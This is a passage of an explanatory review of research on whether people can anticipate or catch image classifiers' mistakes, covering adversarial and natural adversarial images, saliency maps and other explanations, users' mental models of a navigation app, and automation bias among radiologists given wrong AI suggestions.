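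In the third experiment, participants chose among ten labels. They agreed with the machine on 26 per cent of the patterns evolved to be classified as photographed objects. On patterns that a digit-reading network classified as digits, agreement was close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

Participants failed most clearly in the fourth experiment. The researchers started with random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to raise a network's score for some object, until the network classified the image as that object with more than 99 per cent confidence. Participants saw three such images and five real photographs of the object, and had to say which of the three contained it. They did no better than chance, whether the images were made to fool AlexNet or ResNet-18, a later network, and they did not reliably beat chance on any single image. These images look like the television static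 in Zhou and Firestone's Experiment 4, where people beat chance on every picture. People may have done better there because the earlier static contained a faint central shape, visible on close inspection.

Participants in that earlier experiment also improved, from about 23 per cent on the first trial to 35 per cent on the last. Zhou and Firestone suggested that familiarity with such images might help people anticipate the machine. But the same eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so people may have improved by ruling out pictures they had already matched to another label.

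### The original authors' reply

Firestone was a named reviewer of the critical paper, and the journal *eLife* published the reviews with the response from Dujmović and colleagues. His main objection was that the critics had attacked a stronger claim than the one he and Zhou had made. The creators of the evolved patterns had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". He and Zhou had set out to refute that, and all their averages remained above chance in the critics' own table. He compared the result to a diet on which 95 per cent of people lose some weight, which may not be very effective but cannot be called totally ineffective. He also quoted a message from one of the patterns' creators, who agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement.

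Firestone also objected to the new experiments. He argued that people could be expected to choose the competing labels, because the researchers had picked ones that looked right to a person. Low agreement was also unsurprising with 48 labels to choose from, he said, since participants often answered within seconds and could not have read the whole list. He and Zhou had already predicted that any method of making such images would produce some that people could not decipher. But he accepted that people performed at chance on the newly generated images.

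Dujmović and colleagues softened some of their wording but replied that the original paper had made stronger claims than Firestone now said. It had described "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices" and called human intuition a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines classify. Zhou and Firestone had also conjectured that people will tend to see a resemblance to the machine's label if an attack adds visible noise and works on many systems. Dujmović and colleagues added a fifth experiment with 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Participants agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were based on what another group of people had said the images looked like.

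Firestone is right that people get some information from these pictures, but as the critics argue, it isn't much. His objection to the competing labels matters less for supervision than for theories of vision, because a driver predicting how her car will classify something isn't given two labels, one of them absurd. She will always have in mind the labels that come naturally to her, and including such labels reduced agreement almost to chance.

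The two sides also disagree about why people can't predict the classifier's errors on some images. Zhou and Firestone point to the limits of human eyesight. In a well-known example, tiny changes to every pixel make the classifier label a panda a gibbon, and they doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered image. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, which anyone can see. People get no warning from a change they can't see, or from one they see but think unimportant.

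People are slightly sensitive to such alterations. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. The maximum change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 steps on a scale of 255. Participants were asked, for example, which copy looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. They favoured the copy altered to make a network more likely to classify it as a cat, but only by a few percentage points over an even split. This preference is too slight for a supervisor to use, especially without a second copy to compare.

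### Predicting whether the machine will be wrong

Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, tested whether people without special knowledge of AI could predict a classifier's errors. They used natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that many classifiers mislabel. A classifier might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom.

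In Experiment 1, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify and which they would classify correctly. This fully counts as anticipating failures, because participants had to tell them apart from successes. They might have done so just by picking out the odder photographs, so Experiments 2 to 4 tested whether they could predict how the machine would mislabel a picture. They could do this too. Noticing that a bird photograph is unusual does not by itself suggest the label "sundial", so participants must have noticed something about what the picture resembled.

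In the first four experiments, participants chose between two alternatives. In Experiment 5, participants saw images one at a time in a continuous stream, which is much closer to supervising a machine, and could still anticipate misclassifications. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people without training have an intuition for which photographs are difficult to classify, and that human-machine teams may be able to use this skill.

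This is the best evidence that people can anticipate a vision system's errors. It is also more encouraging for supervision than the results with adversarial patterns, because people can usually label a photograph of a bird correctly, whereas a golden blob has no correct label. If they can also tell that the machine will get the photograph wrong, they know both when to intervene and what the correct label is.

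It still matters how good the predictions are, and success in a choice between two pictures can sound better than it is. Suppose each picture gives a person some feeling of how hard it would be for the machine, and that this feeling is on average stronger for pictures the machine gets wrong. With a pair, she only has to pick the picture with the stronger feeling. With a single picture, she needs a cut-off above which she will suspect an error. In the standard model of signal detection theory, the distance between the two averages, *d*′, links the two tasks. The share of pairs that she gets right is

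Φ(*d*′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For single pictures, *d*′ is the difference between her hit rate and her false-alarm rate after both are converted into standard deviations.

A person who picks the misclassified picture in 75 per cent of pairs has a *d*′ of about 0.95. If she judges pictures one at a time with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, she will suspect about 54 per cent of the machine's errors. A person who is right about 90 per cent of pairs would suspect 83 per cent of the errors at the same false-alarm rate. The hypothetical user who quadrupled the number of errors by overriding every answer she suspected had a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. She would get about 83 per cent of pairs right, which most people would consider impressive.

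### Pictures chosen for being extreme

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced the term "natural adversarial example" in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). The way they built their collection, ImageNet-A, shows how unusual such photographs are. They chose 200 of ImageNet's thousand labels, leaving out similar ones so that any confusion would be a glaring mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a mix-up between two breeds of terrier. They then downloaded photographs from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network.

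The researchers ran each network on ten differently cropped versions of a photograph and discarded the photograph if either network labelled any version correctly. They also discarded it if either network gave the correct label a probability of more than 15 per cent. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, they selected clear photographs of a single object by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and 80 went into the collection, though the researchers say they could have chosen hundreds more. The full collection has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, labelled about 2 per cent of them correctly, while the researchers estimate that their graduate students got about 90 per cent right.

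Such a procedure selects the hardest photographs and leaves out those of intermediate difficulty. Telling very hard photographs from ordinary ones is easier than a supervisor's job, which also includes pictures that the machine only just gets right or only just gets wrong. Similarly, a diagnostic test that separates advanced cancer from perfect health may do much worse with early cancer and harmless lumps. Radiologists who use computer-aided detection mostly have to worry about early cancers and harmless lumps.

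Participants could also predict errors from signs of where a photograph came from. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that ImageNet's test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups. The pictures they added came from elsewhere and differ from ImageNet's far more than one part of ImageNet differs from another. If an experimenter mixes the two sets, a participant could score well by expecting an error on any cluttered snapshot. That strategy would help a supervisor only if the classifier also made more errors on cluttered pictures in her work. This is less of a concern in experiments on *how* the machine would mislabel a photograph, because people can't work out which wrong label to expect from a cluttered background alone.

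Many of the errors that Hendrycks and colleagues describe make sense in hindsight. Their networks relied heavily on colour, texture and the backgrounds that often accompany an object, associating snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Someone who knew this could predict that a network might misclassify a feeder with no bird at it. But across frames of one swimming alligator, the label changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. A person might foresee that a half-submerged alligator would be hard to classify, but would have no basis for expecting "lynx" in one frame and "fox squirrel" in another.

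Folke and colleagues argue that these photographs are probably harder to predict than artificial adversarial images, because people can often see that someone has distorted an artificial one. But the photographs have been filtered for extreme difficulty, which makes the test easier in one way.

Errors are also much more common in such experiments than in a useful product, so a participant's suspicions are right more often than a supervisor's would be with the same hit and false-alarm rates. A more realistic experiment would randomly sample the images a working system processes and ask people to predict the outcome for each. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to this by asking people whether an accurate classifier would label individual images correctly.

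### Classifiers that no longer make these mistakes

All these results come from old networks. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ten times as much training data raised accuracy on their photographs by less than ten percentage points, and they expected better network designs to help more. Training on huge numbers of captioned pictures brought larger gains. OpenAI reported in 2021 that its CLIP model labelled about 77 per cent of ImageNet-A correctly, and Google reported about 90 per cent for its CoCa model in 2022, roughly the same as the graduate students.

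The leading models of 2025 and 2026 build on this kind of training, so photographs that almost every classifier once got wrong are now a poor sample of current systems' errors. A user who learned from older software to distrust pictures of birds with long shadows would now mostly raise false alarms. The 2023 experiments show that people could anticipate the errors of the networks of that time on photographs chosen because they defeated those networks. Whether people can anticipate the errors that remain is a separate question, which depends partly on whether those errors resemble human ones. However, a camera in a car or a clinic may run a smaller or older network, and its users may still face the familiar mistakes.

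Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the errors of people and several generations of networks on photographs distorted by blur, noise, low contrast and other effects. They used two measures. The first, error consistency, is the extent to which two observers succeed and fail on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. For example, if two observers are each right on 80 per cent of images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they will match on 68 per cent by chance. The second, misclassification agreement, is how often two observers give the same wrong label when both are wrong.

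To make the comparison fair, the researchers grouped distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy and excluded images so degraded that people could only guess. Under moderate distortion, people tended to misclassify the same images and often gave the same wrong answer. Almost all the models shared fewer errors with people than people shared with each other, so whether one person misread a distorted image was a better guide to another person's response than to almost any model's.

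Models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, made the most human-like errors overall, but no model came close to the level of agreement between people. More accurate models did not reliably make more human-like mistakes. Vision transformers, a newer design than the networks in the earlier experiments, often equalled or beat the older designs on clear images, but their errors were less like people's when images were moderately distorted. The study did not include the newest general-purpose systems, so the overlap between human and machine errors may have grown since. But its results give no reason to expect that a machine's remaining errors will become easier to foresee as its accuracy improves.

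Human and machine errors still overlap to some extent. Under moderate distortion, several models agreed with people on wrong labels almost as much as people agreed with one another, which suggests that some images lead people and machines to the same mistakes. A user could therefore treat her own difficulty as a warning. If fog makes it hard for a driver to tell a lorry from the sky, she has some reason to suspect that the car's vision system is having difficulty too.

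A user who relies on her own difficulty with an image as a warning is most likely to suspect the machine on images that she would also get wrong, where her correction is least useful. She may miss the errors she could best correct, because those images don't feel difficult to her. The natural adversarial examples are an encouraging exception, since people could foresee many of the machine's errors on photographs that they would mostly label correctly. To do that, a person must judge what would be hard for the machine rather than for people, such as a shadow that happens to resemble the arm of a sundial.

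People and classifiers make different errors, which makes a classifier's errors hard for people to predict but also makes people useful as a second opinion. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) compared people and classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and found that suitably combining a person with a machine gave significantly better results than combining any two machines. The person doesn't have to predict the machine's errors for this to work, as long as they classify every image or there is another way to choose which images they classify.

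## Whether practice and explanations make errors easier to predict

People without special training can pick out some of the photographs that a classifier will mislabel. Practice with a particular classifier, or an explanation of how it reaches its answers, might improve that ability. Glasgow and colleagues tested both with a classifier that separated photographs about baseball from those about something else, usually another sport. A network trained on ImageNet turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a second program used those numbers to classify the photograph.

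The 149 participants went through 60 photographs in three blocks of 20. For each photograph, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer and then learned that answer. In every block, the classifier was right on 14 photographs, wrongly labelled three as baseball and missed baseball in the other three. A control group saw each photograph on its own. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours on a map that the researchers had computed from the classifier's numbers. Neighbours on this map have similar numbers but may not look alike to a person.

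The control group averaged 12.0 correct predictions in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third. The group with neighbours averaged 12.3, 13.9 and 14.3. Someone who always trusted the classifier would have scored 14 in each block. Practice alone never brought the average up to that baseline, while practice with neighbours raised it to 0.3 above the baseline in the third block.

Relative to the baseline, a participant gains a point for each error she correctly suspects and loses one for each correct answer she wrongly doubts. In the last block, the controls therefore had an average of 1.2 more false alarms than correct suspicions, while the other group had 0.3 more correct suspicions than false alarms. Even that small surplus might disappear in ordinary use, because the classifier was normally right more than 90 per cent of the time and the researchers had picked photographs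 that lowered its accuracy to 70 per cent.

Participants' confidence was only a weak guide to whether their predictions were correct. Over the last two blocks, each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with about 13 per cent higher odds of a correct prediction. One participant who struggled wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." Some who did well had revised their ideas, deciding for example that the field and the players' uniforms influenced the classifier more than bats and gloves did.

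The neighbours also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves. The control group labelled about 98 per cent correctly throughout. The other group started at 98.9 per cent, then dropped to 92.4 and 93.4 per cent once the neighbours appeared, which is roughly one extra mistake in every 20 photographs. The neighbours helped them predict the classifier's errors but seem to have led some of them to make the same errors. For a supervisor, who needs her own judgement to check the classifier, that harm outweighs the benefit. The researchers had deliberately chosen many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other category, so more typical neighbours might do less harm.

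People sorted these photographs correctly far more often than the classifier did, so anyone responsible for the task would have done best to ignore it. Predicting a classifier's errors would be more useful where people can judge whether it will be right much faster than they can work out the answer themselves.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, Bos, Glasgow and colleagues (2019, *Mental models of AI-based systems*) reported that people did not get better at predicting an image classifier over several trials. People also tended to assume that the classifier saw images the way they did. Most feedback supports this assumption, because a classifier that is usually right will usually agree with the person.

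### Practice with a machine that has habits

Practice helped much more in experiments with a visual question-answering model, which takes a photograph and a written question about it and picks one of 1,000 possible answers. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) first asked 88 people with no experience of the model to predict whether it would answer various questions correctly. Their predictions were right 59.9 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 61.5 per cent they would have scored by always predicting success. They expected the model to succeed in three-quarters of cases and were often confident that it could count, though it counted badly. The published figures imply that they foresaw about 30 per cent of the model's failures and wrongly predicted failure in about 21 per cent of the cases where it succeeded.

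*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) also describes the main experiment, in which each participant got a single question, such as "Is it raining?", for 100 photographs. The first 50 were for practice and the other 50 were the test. People who received no feedback during practice correctly predicted whether the model would succeed or fail in 62.7 per cent of the test cases. Those who learned the outcome after each practice photograph did 13 percentage points better.

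| Study and condition | Always trusting | People's predictions | Correct suspicions minus false alarms, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow and colleagues, controls, first block | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| Glasgow and colleagues, controls, last block | 70% | 64% | −6 |
| Glasgow and colleagues, with neighbours, last block | 70% | 71.5% | +1.5 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, varied questions, no practice | 61.5% | 59.9% | −1.6 |
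| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, one question, no feedback | 58.3% | 62.7% | +4.4 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, one question, after feedback | 58.3% | 75.8% | +17.5 |

Other participants had to predict the model's exact answer. Feedback raised their accuracy from 21 to 51 per cent. Someone who always chose the model's most frequent answer to the question would have scored 31 per cent, so people had learned more than which answer it gave most often.

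The model's answers followed patterns that people could describe. It tended to answer "no" to the question about rain whatever the photograph showed, to give the time as "daytime" rather than a clock reading, and to estimate the number of people from the general layout of the scene. Because the question stayed the same, participants could notice such a pattern within 50 examples. The baseball classifier's mistakes may not have followed such simple patterns. Drivers have a harder task than either group, because they face a different problem every few seconds and get little feedback. The question-answering model also dates from 2016, and later systems may not follow such obvious patterns.

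Practice material that makes a model's answers easier to guess can leave people less able to predict them later. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained some people with single photographs and others with montages of 4 to 16 photographs that had all drawn the same answer from the model. During practice, the montage group guessed 69 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 49 per cent for the single-photograph group. But when both groups were tested on single photographs without feedback, the montage group scored 42 per cent and the other group 51. Looking for what a group of pictures has in common apparently did not prepare people to judge one picture at a time. A training course that shows users a collection of similar failures could have the same weakness.

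### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map, or heat map, highlights the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's answer. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the usual argument for these maps, that both novices and experts can read them easily and that they help detect unexpected behaviour.

There are several ways to compute a saliency map. Perturbation methods hide parts of the picture and look for a small portion sufficient to keep the network's answer stable. Grad-CAM works backwards from the answer to the network's last image-processing layers and finds the regions that contributed most to the score. SmoothGrad traces the answer back to individual pixels, repeats this for several copies of the picture with random noise added, and averages the results.

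Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave some participants Grad-CAM maps, others the question-answering model's own attention maps, and others a chart of its confidence in its five leading answers. None of these significantly improved people's predictions, with or without feedback. The groups were small, with 14 people for each explanation and task in the 2017 version, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

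The maps did contain some information about failures. The researchers trained small networks to predict when the model would be wrong. A network given the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73 per cent of the time, while one given the question and a description of the photograph was right 65 per cent of the time. But these networks learned from about 81,000 examples, and the human participants had 50. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

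### Maps that made people worse

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that saliency maps can even make a classifier's errors harder to predict. They showed online workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier had mislabelled, along with the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. The other four options were chosen at random from the rest of ImageNet's labels. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of the photograph, made with the three methods described above.

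In the first experiment, workers chose the right option 73 per cent of the time with maps and 81 per cent without them. The two conditions used different photographs, and many people took part in both. The second experiment removed these weaknesses by using the same 200 new photographs in both conditions and a different group of workers for each. Accuracy was again lower with maps, at 63 per cent compared with 73 per cent without them.

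Shen and Huang sorted the classifier's errors by their probable cause. In the second experiment, the results were as follows.

| Probable cause of the wrong label | Photographs | Accuracy with maps | Accuracy without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles something else | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The classifier relied on part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| The classifier labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
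| The classifier relied on the surroundings | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The maps reduced performance most when the object resembled something else or the surroundings had misled the classifier. The small gains for errors that involved part of an object or a second object could be due to chance.

A saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not how the classifier interpreted them, which may explain the pattern. If a classifier mistakes one animal for a similar one, the map will highlight the animal, just as it would if the label were right. A person without a map would ask what else the animal looks like, which is a good way to guess the classifier's wrong label, but a person with a map may search the highlighted patch for a special clue instead. When an error comes from the surroundings, highlighting can hide them. For example, the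 classifier labeled one bathroom photograph "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible. Anyone who sees the whole room can guess this error, but a mask that blacks out half the room makes it harder. Highlighting is more useful when the classifier has picked out the wrong object, because knowing which object it used is then most of what a person needs to predict the label.

Shen and Huang also suggest that the maps may represent the network's workings too crudely, or may work worst on the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Seeing five maps at once may also have confused people who would have coped with one. As in Zhou and Firestone's experiments, the workers knew every label was wrong and only had to guess which error the classifier had made.

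More faithful maps might not make a model easier to predict. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correctly explanations of this kind identified the features behind a model's decisions, then asked people to predict those decisions. More correct explanations did not necessarily lead to better predictions. The study used abstract time series rather than images, so it is only indirect evidence about vision systems.

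### Explanations that users can question

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, built a bird classifier that lets users test their ideas about the machine, which a fixed map does not. It divides a photograph into a grid of 49 patches and compares them with patches of known birds. The user can choose which patches it should rely on and see whether its answer changes. For example, the classifier may mistake a cardinal for a summer tanager when it uses only patches of the body, then identify it correctly when the user adds the beak.

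The participants, 18 people with expertise in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions to accept or reject the classifier's original answer, which was wrong half the time. They were right in 73.6 per cent of cases with the interactive version and 72.7 per cent with fixed explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With either version, they rejected only about 60 per cent of the wrong answers and also rejected 13 to 15 per cent of the correct ones, so about four in five rejections were right. If the classifier had been wrong in 5 per cent of cases and participants had rejected wrong and correct answers at the same rates, fewer than one in five rejections would have been right.

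When the classifier's first answer was wrong, users rejected it 65 per cent of the time if the classifier switched to the correct answer after they redirected it, but only 53 per cent of the time if it kept the same answer. Some users seem to have taken an unchanged answer as a sign that the classifier was right, although a classifier can be consistently wrong.

This experiment concerns a vision system but tests error detection rather than anticipation, because participants saw the classifier's answer before they judged it. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), another study of bird classifiers, comes closer to testing anticipation. It measures how often people choose the same bird as the classifier, whether or not the classifier is right, separately from how often they name the bird correctly. But a person who knows birds well will match an accurate classifier most of the time without understanding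 how it works. To show that an explanation helps people foresee errors, researchers would need to look at matches on the pictures the classifier gets wrong.

A more promising kind of explanation breaks the machine's answer into claims that a person can check. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that first detect whether named features are present and then predict the label from those features alone. In the vision experiment, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. The classifier reported on six features, such as a striped chest or a white throat. If it missed the stripes on a bird's chest, a user could see the mistake, correct that entry and get a new answer.

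Each participant judged ten birds, of which the classifier got eight right. Unaided participants were right 73 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 79 per cent for people who saw only the classifier's answer, 82 per cent for those who also saw the features and 83 per cent for those who could change them. Someone who always accepted the classifier's answer would have scored 80 per cent. The differences among the three aided groups were too small to rule out chance, and the clear gains over unaided participants came from birds the classifier had labelled correctly. Seeing the features may have helped people accept right answers more than it helped them notice wrong ones.

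Over a third of the people who could change the features never did. The rest scored 86 per cent overall and 65 per cent on the birds that the classifier got wrong. The researchers acknowledge that these people may have been more diligent, although leaving out the equivalent people in a second experiment did not raise scores in the same way. Participants were sensible in their changes, altering 33 per cent of the entries that were wrong and only 5 per cent of those that were right. The researchers had also selected photographs in which all six features were clearly visible, which would not always be the case in a working system.

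The second experiment used emails instead of images. Participants classified them as legitimate or fraudulent with help from features such as "time pressure", which are more subjective than chest stripes. Correcting these features did not make participants more accurate.

### Which machines people can predict

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that an algorithm must meet three conditions for people to foresee what it will do. It must be based on an idea that people would think of, that idea must be a single one rather than a patchwork, and the algorithm must apply it much as a person would. The program's complexity does not matter in itself. For example, a large language model that sorts posts into political and non-political ones is easy to predict because people already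 know what politics is.

The experiment tested the theory on rankings of social media posts, not on vision systems. Each of 1,250 people saw posts in the order chosen by one of 25 algorithms, practised with feedback and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85 per cent of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54 per cent when it failed at least one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most participants had an idea of the algorithm that did not fully match the real one. Those whose idea did fully match scored 97.5 per cent, which suggests that people seldom had difficulty applying a rule.

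Popowski and colleagues use image classifiers to illustrate the conditions. A program that picks out ten dog breeds with nothing in common fails the second condition, and one that often confuses cats and dogs fails the third. A good classifier is predictable because it usually gives the answer a person would, but its errors are the cases in which it doesn't, so the theory is less encouraging for supervisors than the 85 per cent suggests. In the experiment, people could predict a ranking by number of likes at least 80 per cent of the time, but only just over 60 per cent when the researchers added random noise to the counts.

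Under the theory, people may still be able to predict errors that follow a simple and familiar pattern. For instance, 50 examples were enough for people to learn that the question-answering model tends to answer "no" to the question about rain. If an error depends on an obscure combination of texture and camera angle, more examples may not help.

### Users' own theories in the street

In daily use, people form theories about a machine's errors without a researcher to tell them whether they are right. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *NavSight in the Wild* with 12 people who have low vision, meaning partial sight that glasses cannot fully correct. For about a week, the participants walked with an iPhone app that recognises 21 kinds of object, such as kerbs, cars and pedestrians, and outlines or colours them on the screen.

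All 12 people noticed errors by comparing the screen with what they could see. One also relied on common sense, and became suspicious when the app showed a pavement as scattered pieces rather than a continuous strip. Five people developed explanations for the errors, and several of them changed their behaviour as a result. One found the app accurate when she held the phone still but saw the outlines flicker when she walked, so she held it upright. Two believed it would recognise objects better if they selected fewer kinds, so they shortened their lists. Another thought it had become more accurate when she switched from coloured patches to outlines.

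To protect privacy, Wu and colleagues kept no record of the camera images or the app's recognition results, so they could not check these theories directly. But the app's design makes some of them more plausible than others. The app runs its recognition model on each camera image before drawing the effects the user has chosen, so the choice of outlines or patches should not affect what it recognises, and the number of selected objects probably has little effect. Both beliefs would still have seemed true, because a shorter list leaves fewer mistakes on the screen, and an outline, unlike a solid patch, lets the user see that the object underneath is really there. The theory about walking is more plausible, since the app's results did vary from one camera image to the next.

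Several users also blamed the surroundings, and there is better evidence for this. They reported mistakes on wet pavements, under the broken shadows of trees and at crossings with unusual markings, and their screenshots include examples of all three. In the researchers' tests on street photographs, the app missed 79 per cent of pedestrian crossings but only 17 per cent of cars. A user who had learned to trust the app on cars but not on crossings would have had a useful mental model.

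Two users wrongly concluded that the app had broken. They had set it to darken the background completely, so the screen went black whenever there was nothing to highlight. One took three days to discover the cause, and the other had to ask the researchers. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found that people adjust their mental models in response to an AI's explanations, but in a way that favours what they already believe, so misconceptions can persist and even build up. Their experiments used an investment game and apartment prices, not images.

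Two other users could find no explanation for the app's errors. It outlined a drinks bottle as a pole but missed a bench nearby, and it marked some handrails as fences but not others. Both users came to trust the app less in general, which would make a person more cautious everywhere without helping her know where caution is needed.

Comparing the screen with the street also worked least well where users most needed help. In rain, both the users and the app had trouble distinguishing the kerb from the pavement. Two people reported that the app sometimes coloured a step as part of the pavement, which hid the change in height from users who relied on the app to see it.

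## Experiments that show radiologists and other image readers wrong machine answers

A user who cannot foresee an error may still notice it once the machine has answered. Planted-error studies test this by counting how often readers read an image correctly despite a wrong machine answer. Some experimenters make up the answers and tell readers they come from an AI. Others run a real product and select images it got wrong.

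Readers in these studies see the machine's answer before they commit to their own, so the studies do not measure whether they can predict its errors. A radiologist who rejects a false mark may not have predicted that the software would get that scan wrong.

A study also needs unaided readings to measure the harm done by wrong advice. Suppose radiologists read 60 per cent of a set of images correctly on their own, 80 per cent with correct advice and 45 per cent with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points. A study without unaided readings would show only the 35-point gap between correct and wrong advice, 20 points of which are the benefit of correct advice.

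### Wrong grades for mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known radiology study with deliberately planted errors. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists did not grade any mammograms without a suggestion.

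| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists usually gave a wrong grade when the suggestion was wrong. But a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong grade, so the last column gives only the minimum share of wrong suggestions that each group suspected. A wrong grade also does not always harm the patient. For example, the two lowest grades for a complete examination both send a woman back to routine screening.

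The radiologists also departed from about one in five correct suggestions. If the rates in the middle column apply to the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40, very experienced radiologists graded about 71 per cent of those 40 mammograms correctly, and inexperienced radiologists about 62 per cent. Someone who always accepted the suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. If the machine were wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, very experienced radiologists performing at the same rates would correct about 23 errors in 1,000 cases and change about 168 correct grades to wrong ones.

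*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the system's first ten suggestions, all correct, as a way to establish its credibility. Its accuracy then dropped to 70 per cent without warning. Radiologists who judged the system by its early record would have trusted it too much, and a product that has worked well for months gives its users even more reason to relax.

The high error rate could distort the result in either direction. People tend to overlook rare errors, so radiologists might catch a smaller share of them in a clinic, but they might also check more carefully when a mistake could harm a patient. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, which tend to occur on difficult images. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to incorrect advice but doesn't estimate the size of the effect in routine screening. According to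 Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with reading without AI. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore doesn't measure how much the wrong suggestions harmed their performance.

### False marks on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested readers with a commercial product and the errors it actually made. The software marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine readers examined 20 scans twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark.

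Three of the readers were trainees with no more than a year of experience in brain imaging. Without the software, they were certain that 19 of 30 falsely marked places had no aneurysm. When they saw the marks, they were certain about only 7, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the places instead of 9. Three moderately experienced readers were certain about 18 places without the marks and 14 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Three specialists in brain imaging were certain about 19 places both with and without the marks.

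The false marks were on normal structures that resemble aneurysms, most often a loop in an artery. A specialist has seen many such loops and can recognise one on a second look. This may explain why the false marks did not sway the specialists. However, the group had only three people, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

The trainees had good reason to follow the software's marks, even though some were false. They found 69 per cent of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software.

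Half the scans in the study had a false mark, far more than readers would see in a clinic. Using typical accuracy figures for such software and assuming that 2 per cent of people have an aneurysm, Kim and colleagues estimate that about 16 per cent of results in a clinic would be false positives. But because aneurysms are so rare, only about one positive result in nine would be right. Readers in a clinic might therefore become quicker to dismiss correct marks.

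The study did not test readers on aneurysms that the software had missed. Many of the readers trusted that the software's makers had designed it to miss very few, and showed little concern that it might miss one.

### Cancers that the machine leaves unmarked

More than 20 years ago, researchers in Britain found signs that such trust can be harmful. In a trial of a CAD product called R2 ImageChecker, 50 film readers each examined 180 sets of mammograms with and without its marks. The software missed too few cancers in that trial to study how readers respond to its misses. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 new cases. These included 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. The researchers kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the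 trial so that readers would not notice how much worse the software performed on the new cases.

Twenty readers used the software on these cases and recalled only 52 per cent of the women with cancer. To find out whether the software had misled them or the cancers were very hard to see, the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the software. This second group caught significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the software had missed. According to Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, readers with the software caught 21 per cent of the cancers it had missed, while readers without it caught 46 per cent. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences in skill may account for part of the gap.

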